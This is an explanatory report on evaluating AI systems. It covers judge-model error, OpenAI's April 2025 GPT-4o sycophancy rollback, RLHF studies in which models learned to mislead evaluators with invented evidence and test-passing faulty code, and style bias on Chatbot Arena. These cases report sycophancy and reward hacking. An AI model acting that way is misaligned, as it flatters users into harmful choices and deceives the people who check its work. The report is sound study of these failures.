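
| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 200 | 250 |
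| Share of harmful replies the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| Share of harmless replies the judge flags | 5% | 2% |
| Harmful and flagged | 180 | 150 |
| Harmless but flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 165 |

Harm has risen by a quarter, but the judge's grades show the developer a fall of a quarter. The judge is right about 91% of the replies across both sets, so the developer would not notice the problem from the judge's overall accuracy.

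Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula for this kind of distortion. In terms of the example:

measured change − true change = error after − error before

error = f(1 − p) − mp

Here p is the share of replies that are harmful, f is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags, and m is the share of harmful replies that it misses. The error in the measured share of harmful replies is +2 percentage points before training and −8.5 after it. This change of −10.5 points turns a true increase of 5 points into a measured decrease of 5.5.

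If the judge had kept its original error rates, it would have flagged 262 or 263 replies after training and correctly shown an increase, though one slightly smaller than the real one. Error rates that stay the same shrink a difference but preserve its direction, as long as the judge is better than chance. Even a small change in the error rates can reverse a small effect. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge that recognises good outputs 3 points less often after a change turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points.

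Crayton tested an automated scorer that looked for unsupported claims in six models' answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's overall F1 score was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how Crayton prompted the models. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often after a follow-up that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. A reference rater found a difference of only 2.3 points, which could have been noise. However, the reference rater was also a language model, and the differences between false positive rates were not statistically significant.

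Developers can use human labels to correct a judge's score, but labels from one model may not be enough to correct the judge's scores for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one system to another. A correct comparison in one test also doesn't guarantee that the judge will compare other models correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a judge that greatly overestimated the accuracy of two models by nearly the same amount, so its estimate of the difference between them was right by luck.

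An effect can also be real even when the judge used to measure it makes many errors. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) studied whether safety training makes models withhold cultural knowledge, and used an automated judge to identify refusals. People reviewed 500 of the responses the judge labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. The effect remained after the researchers relabelled the likely mistakes across 26 models and repeated the analysis.

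## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and felt wrong to testers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version had done well on OpenAI's tests, and users who tried it early seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days for being sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

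### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, according to its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Staff watched early use over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

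Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

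### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

The most suspected change was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs data probably made the model's replies more agreeable.

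*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) attributes the update's problems to overoptimization, which also ruined the summaries in OpenAI's Reddit experiment. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. OpenAI has not published the design or weight of this reward signal.

Two changes can each pass a test alone and still fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' approval gives the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Two proposed changes would each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to the approval signal.

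| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one alone | 80% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 60% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a developer ablated either change, the honest reply would still win. But each change cuts its lead by 0.12, so the two together turn a lead of 0.20 into a deficit of 0.04. The developer would have had some warning of this only by recording the size of the lead, rather than just which reply won.

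An ablation measures a component's effect alongside one particular set of other components, and that effect can differ when the others change. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since three changes require 8 models and ten require 1,024. Building the combined model and then removing one change at a time requires only 11 models for ten changes. OpenAI has published no such comparison for the April update, and it called its own explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a similar account. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

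OpenAI evaluated the model with all the changes combined, but this was not enough because its release process had no test for sycophancy. Staff were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not yet produced a required test for new models.

### Four kinds of evidence

Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | What it showed | Formal power to block a launch |
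|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | No |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harmful requests from malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Yes |
| A/B tests | Clicks and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | No |
| Vibe checks | Experts' impressions after long use | Some thought it felt slightly off | No |

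Even some of the safety evaluations had little power. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

An A/B test gives a small group of users the new model and compares their responses with those of people using the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of the update and ran this test on the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

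The vibe checks were a form of inspection. Experts who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, talked to the new model and judged whether it behaved well. They gave no score to compare with the A/B result, and OpenAI followed the users' preference over the experts' judgment.

### Many users' clicks against a few experts' unease

The A/B result was also human judgment, collected as clicks, so this was not simply a case of people being right and a metric being wrong. Users reacted to the replies in front of them, while the experts considered how the model ought to behave, and both could have been accurate about what they were judging. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

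Users were also badly placed to detect flattery because they were the ones receiving it. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and rates the reply. A paid rater who reads a stranger's business plan has less reason to enjoy praise for it, though even detached raters can approve of wrong answers when a model argues for them well. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test. This is like filtering training data with a toxicity classifier and then using the same classifier to grade the result.

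Whether users return daily is also an unreliable sign of quality. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so frequent use doesn't necessarily mean that users are benefiting. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

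The public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most people disliked the update. Lambert suggests the model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI published no figures that would settle this. But a model that encourages impulsive decisions can do serious harm even if most users are happy with it.

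Accounts differ on how specifically the experts identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

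A specific complaint would have been much easier for OpenAI to turn into a test than a report that the model "felt off." For example, staff could have written 200 prompts containing bad ideas and counted how often each version praised them. If the old version praised 20% and the new one 40%, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

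Inspection may also have missed part of the problem. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly said this of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no warning from the vibe check on GG. Comparing HH only with GG would have missed any flattery already present in GG and measured only what HH added.

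### The promise to block launches

In its review, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests and other metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to vibe checks.

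OpenAI published the first results in August, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, a sample of the chat model's replies showed 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less for paying users. These tests were better suited to detecting sycophancy than the April ones because they measured it directly instead of measuring users' approval. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and it didn't say whether a separate grader produced the published results. If the same grader was used for both, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader could detect.

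OpenAI also played down a poor score after researchers read the outputs. The GPT-5 chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of exploitative sexual content, but the researchers judged the violations to be of low severity.

Later system cards focus on related harms. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added emotional reliance and mental health to the standard review before release, but gave no sycophancy score. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on emotional reliance, where higher is better, slightly below the 0.986 of the model it replaced but far above the 0.688 of the August version. Live tests also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI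 released the model and said it would keep investigating.

Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, has a section on sycophancy. Both include tests in which a simulated user holds a long, difficult conversation with the model. In the self-harm test, 96.7% of the previous model's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline was statistically significant and meant that the share of violations tripled. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in live tests, released the model and promised to investigate the disparity, as it had with GPT-5.5 Instant three months earlier.

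As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a launch with reassuring results from a test on live users, despite a warning from another source. But this time the warning came from an automated score on deliberately hard conversations, and the live test measured bad replies instead of approval. The live test was weak because its sample was small. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that such replies are so rare that small A/B tests give very uncertain estimates.

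OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had also introduced formal alignment evaluations that could block a model before wide internal use. It is harder to establish whether a vibe check has ever stopped a deployment. System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so a model held back because testers felt uneasy would normally have no card.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to care about approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users objected that the newer model was cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean 100,000 people. In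 October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, described a growing effort at OpenAI to make ChatGPT disagree with users when they are wrong.

### How often unease is a false alarm

The April warning is memorable because a failure followed it. Updates that felt odd to testers but caused no trouble don't get public reviews. Lambert says that odd-feeling models are common and that relying on such impressions "feels risky". In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica doubts that experts' views of a model's personality are stable or very informative about its actual risks.

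Suppose a company develops 100 updates, of which 5 are harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5. How much their unease is worth depends on the other 95:

| Testers | Warnings about harmful updates | Warnings about harmless updates | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Easily worried | 4 | 19 | 17% |

The GPT-4o case is compatible with either row. Even the easily worried testers might be worth heeding. Blocking every update they dislike would cause 19 needless delays and prevent 4 harmful releases, a worthwhile trade if a harmful release is more than about five times as bad as a needless delay. But a company needs to know its testers' record to make that calculation.

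To build one, testers would have to write down their verdict on every candidate before seeing its scores, including what bothered them and whether they would block it. The company would then record what happened after release, including failures nobody predicted. It could also occasionally give testers the current model under a new name to measure how often they feel uneasy when nothing has changed.

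Blocked updates are the hardest to score because the public never uses them, so there are no public results to check the testers' judgment against. A longer trial with volunteers could supply some of the missing results. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so a useful record would also have to include the many candidates it tested but never released.

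## Training on human approval that made wrong answers more convincing

OpenAI had no answer key for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so nobody could count how often users had approved of a bad reply. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks where such approvals can be counted. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for its Reddit summarizers. After the training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

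### Two tasks with a right answer

The first task was reading comprehension, with multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

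The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on examples of each task, then continued with reinforcement learning. They tried three rewards:

- For the reading questions, a general reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- Also for the reading questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages.
- For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

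The third reward used no human ratings, but it imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

The final evaluation used 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer to each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dismissed candidates who did badly in a practice round, and they paid more for correct verdicts. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

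| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up with accuracy below 50%.

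The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's answers. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result does not come from a few gullible people.

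The correct answers for the reading task also came from people. Three to five readers decided each one without a time limit, so the conflict on that task was between hurried and unhurried human judgment. Only the programming task compared human judgment with an automated check.

### Why evaluators believed the wrong answers

Before the reinforcement learning, many of the model's wrong arguments were easy to spot because they started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its evidence looked relevant. The model invented some of that evidence, including statistics that convinced one evaluator, and quoted some selectively from the passage.

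The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even when they failed most of the full test set. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and their structure was harder to follow. On one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but evaluators caught only the original model's error.

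Reading a few examples was enough to spot the overoptimized Reddit summaries, but Wen and colleagues warn that reading examples may not work here, because convincing wrong answers can mislead developers too.

For comparison, they trained models directly on the answer key. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in wrong answers that evaluators accepted was much smaller than after training on the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the effect, which depended heavily on what the reward measured.

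### Missing text in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment, but their attempt to reproduce it became a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they retrained the reading model, it chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers had not noticed that their starting model picked B for 88.5% of questions.

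The code contained two likely causes. During training, it cut each passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the reading model usually could not find the right answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could not recognise a right answer either. Training could therefore reward little except a plausible argument.

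Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the two faults but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text had probably kept the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose in that run, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

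Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also have to shorten long inputs, and that real raters have no time to check long documents. The second point reasonably defends using a reward model that cannot see the passage. Training a model mostly on questions it cannot answer is harder to defend, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

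The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces a model whose wrong answers convince people. It does not overturn the human results, because evaluators had the passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and recruited no evaluators, so their study doesn't show how persuasive the corrected model's wrong answers are, and the model is still wrong 28% of the time. The programming experiment had milder faults. The code shortened about 30% of the problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

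*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. RLHF increased the share of replies with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading.

Wen and colleagues' models are small and old, and newer ones can be much more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered people towards wrong answers more effectively than humans with a financial incentive to do so. However, the models had instructions to mislead, so the study shows that they can mislead people, not that training on approval teaches them to.

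### Confidence hides errors

Raters can also misjudge answers from models not trained to persuade them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table excludes refusals.

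| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three styles in opposite orders. If a developer had trained a cautious model to sound assertive, the crowdworkers would have reported more than two-thirds fewer factual errors.

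The researchers' figures come from only 50 to 60 outputs per style, so the rise in real errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. Length may also explain part of the rise, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for the same style is too large to dismiss as chance or an effect of length, although the researchers knew what they were hoping to find.

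Overall ratings had a similar weakness. In a first experiment without the hidden instructions, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the second, assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. Raters also preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem.

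Asking raters to score accuracy separately may not fix this. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers and found that evaluators rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately improved language models' judgments but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

### Length, formatting and tone on Chatbot Arena

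Chatbot Arena's users vote on their own prompts, usually without an answer key. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much style affects those votes. The organisation, which ran the site, normally gives each model a strength score that best predicts who wins. For this analysis it added a term for style:

probability that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γz)

As in the reward model for Reddit summaries, σ turns a difference into a probability. For length, z starts as the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by the sum of those lengths. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled z to compare length with other features. γ measures how strongly each feature predicts the vote.

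Length had the largest effect, with γ = 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold text. Between two equally strong models, a rescaled length difference of 1 would give the longer reply a 56% chance of winning. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from joint 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from joint 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

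Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, also examined emojis and tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses are observational, and neither proves that voters made mistakes. A longer reply may be better because it includes the reasoning, and adjusting for length would then remove some real quality along with the style.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for these votes, ranked second on the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it dropped to fifth with the adjustment for style. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have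 made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The style adjustment moved the experimental version by only three places, far less than the gap between the two versions. Voters may have responded to features the adjustment missed, such as tone, or the experimental version may have been better in other ways. Small differences in score can also produce large gaps in rank. But a developer who took the second-place rank as evidence about the public model would have been badly wrong, because people had voted on the experimental version.

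Very little biased data may be enough to teach a model such preferences. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of format bias, found that biasing less than 1% of the data introduced a significant bias.

### Helping evaluators find errors

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their study cannot show how much either would help. The unhurried readers behind QuALITY's answer key and the careful checks by Hosking and colleagues suggest that slower work catches more errors. But slower work is expensive, so other researchers have tried using AI to help ordinary evaluators.

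One method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had heard only one side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued both sides of a debate or acted as a single adviser arguing for one answer, which was sometimes wrong.

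| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain from debate is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. There were two options, so judges who answered at random after the debate would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. With fewer than 100 judges in each group, the difference between the final scores for debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser. But on QuALITY itself, earlier short debates did not help judges who could not read the full passage.

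Another method is to send people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the machine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's language model. Individual raters judged the sentences' factual accuracy correctly 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI checker that searched the web. The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

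The researchers then showed raters different parts of the checker's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing its verdict and reasoning made raters more accurate when the checker was right but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right and did not measurably lower it when the checker was wrong. With this help, the combined method reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set.

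When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, the raters' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were alone.

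## How systematic the disagreements are

Individual cases show that metrics and people can disagree. To measure how often, researchers have people judge many models, then count how often a metric puts two models in the same order as people do. The largest such count comes from machine translation, where the best metric matched people on 83% of all pairs and on 96.5% of the pairs where people saw a clear difference.

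### Counting pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs for which the metric picks the same winner as people. For the eight image models that Kamath and colleagues tested, GenEval got 25 of the 28 pairs right, or 89%, despite errors of up to 17.7 points in its scores. These are the three pairs it reversed, using the original short prompts:

| People's winner | GenEval's winner | Gap in human scores | Gap in GenEval scores |
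|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Bagel | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Each human score comes from 553 images, so the margin of error for the gap between two scores is roughly 3 to 5 points. Only Gemini's lead over Bagel is clearly larger than that. The other two reversals could be errors in the human ranking.

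Many studies report a rank correlation instead. Kendall's tau (τ) uses the same pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

For GenEval, τ is (25 − 3) ÷ 28, or 0.79. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a respectable-looking τ of 0.5 means that the metric gets one pair in four wrong. Spearman's rho (ρ) uses each model's position in the two rankings:

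ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models. Both correlations run from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

The result depends heavily on which models and prompts are counted. For the six models also tested with longer prompts, GenEval ranked 12 of 15 pairs the same way people did with the short prompts but only 8 of 15 with the long ones, about what guessing would achieve. GenEval's average error grew only slightly with the long prompts, from 10.1 points to 10.7. But people gave five of the six models scores within 4 points of each other, so even modest errors were enough to change their ranking.

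### Clear differences and close calls

Researchers often validate a metric on a mixture of good and bad systems, then use it to compare a new system with a slightly older one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that recent summarization papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. To measure how much this mismatch matters, they recalculated τ using only pairs of systems with scores that close together. The percentages in the table are the pairwise accuracies that each τ would imply if there were no ties.

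| Pairs included | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 (73%) | 0.73 (87%) |
| ROUGE-1 scores within 0.5 points | 0.08 (54%) | 0.00 (50%) |

For a typical published improvement, ROUGE was therefore almost no better than chance. BERTScore did better but also declined, from 0.77 for all pairs in SummEval to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

These estimates are rough because the closest fifth of SummEval contains only 24 pairs, and people judged just 100 summaries from each system. Deutsch and colleagues estimate that two human evaluations of that size, using different articles, would agree at a τ of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Even with every pair included, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

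Machine translation has far more data. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) uses 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems, collected at Microsoft over about three years. Bilingual annotators compared each translation with the original sentence and scored it from 0 to 100. The paper reports pairwise accuracy for 12 metrics. The table shows two of them: BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. The last row is calculated from the first two.

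| Pairs included | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| People saw a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| People saw a very significant difference (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| People saw no significant difference | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |

The human ranking of the pairs in the last row may be due to chance, so the low accuracy there does not necessarily reflect errors in the metrics. The second row, where the human verdicts are clear, is a fairer test. BLEU ranked 203 of those pairs the opposite way from humans, almost one in eight, and in half of the 203 the BLEU scores differed by more than 1.3 points. Researchers have often treated a difference of 1 or 2 points as reliable.

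Averages over all pairs also hide domains where a metric does poorly. On parliamentary debates, BLEU's accuracy for clear human verdicts was only 61.5%, while COMET's was 93.6%. That comparison had only 78 pairs, but the gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

### The rating form changes the answer

Pairwise accuracy treats the human ranking as correct, but that ranking can depend on how researchers ask the question. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 judgments of images from four models. Depending on the form, raters scored how well an image matched its prompt, marked which words of the prompt it matched, answered questions about its contents, or chose between two images.

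The rating forms sometimes produced different rankings. On prompts from existing datasets, raters who marked individual words gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a higher average score than a version of Imagen (0.86 compared with 0.74), while raters who answered questions scored Imagen higher (0.84 compared with 0.76). Whether a metric that ranks Imagen higher agrees with human raters therefore depends on which form the raters used.

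The results also depended on the prompts. Half came from existing datasets, and the researchers created the other half to test skills such as counting and drawing text. The table shows how often each of four metrics picked the image that raters preferred from a pair. Unlike VQAScore, the researchers' own Gecko metric checks each part of the prompt with a separate question. VNLI is a model trained to judge whether text matches an image.

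| Metric | Existing prompts | Skill-based prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| VNLI | 54.4% | 72.7% |
| VQAScore | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| Gecko | 72.2% | 78.8% |

A study that used only existing prompts would have found CLIP and VNLI equally poor. Even the ranking of metrics can depend on whether they are compared with raters' scores or with raters' preferences between images. On existing prompts, a question-based metric called DSG correlated better with raters' scores than PyramidCLIP did (0.47 compared with 0.27), but it picked the preferred image much less often (49.6% compared with 64.3%).

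These figures concern single images. To rank whole models, Wiles and colleagues used only prompts on which raters tended to agree. CLIP still scored some models as worse than a rival when raters had judged them better, but none of the other metrics did.

### Six face generators

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) is often cited for the claim that FID has nothing to do with human judgment. For face generators, it reports a Spearman correlation of −0.029 between FID and the human error rate, a score that Stein and colleagues later adopted. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a lower FID is better and so is a higher error rate.

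That correlation rests on just six results, from two collections of faces:

| Model | Face collection | Human error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, not truncated | FFHQ | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN | CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

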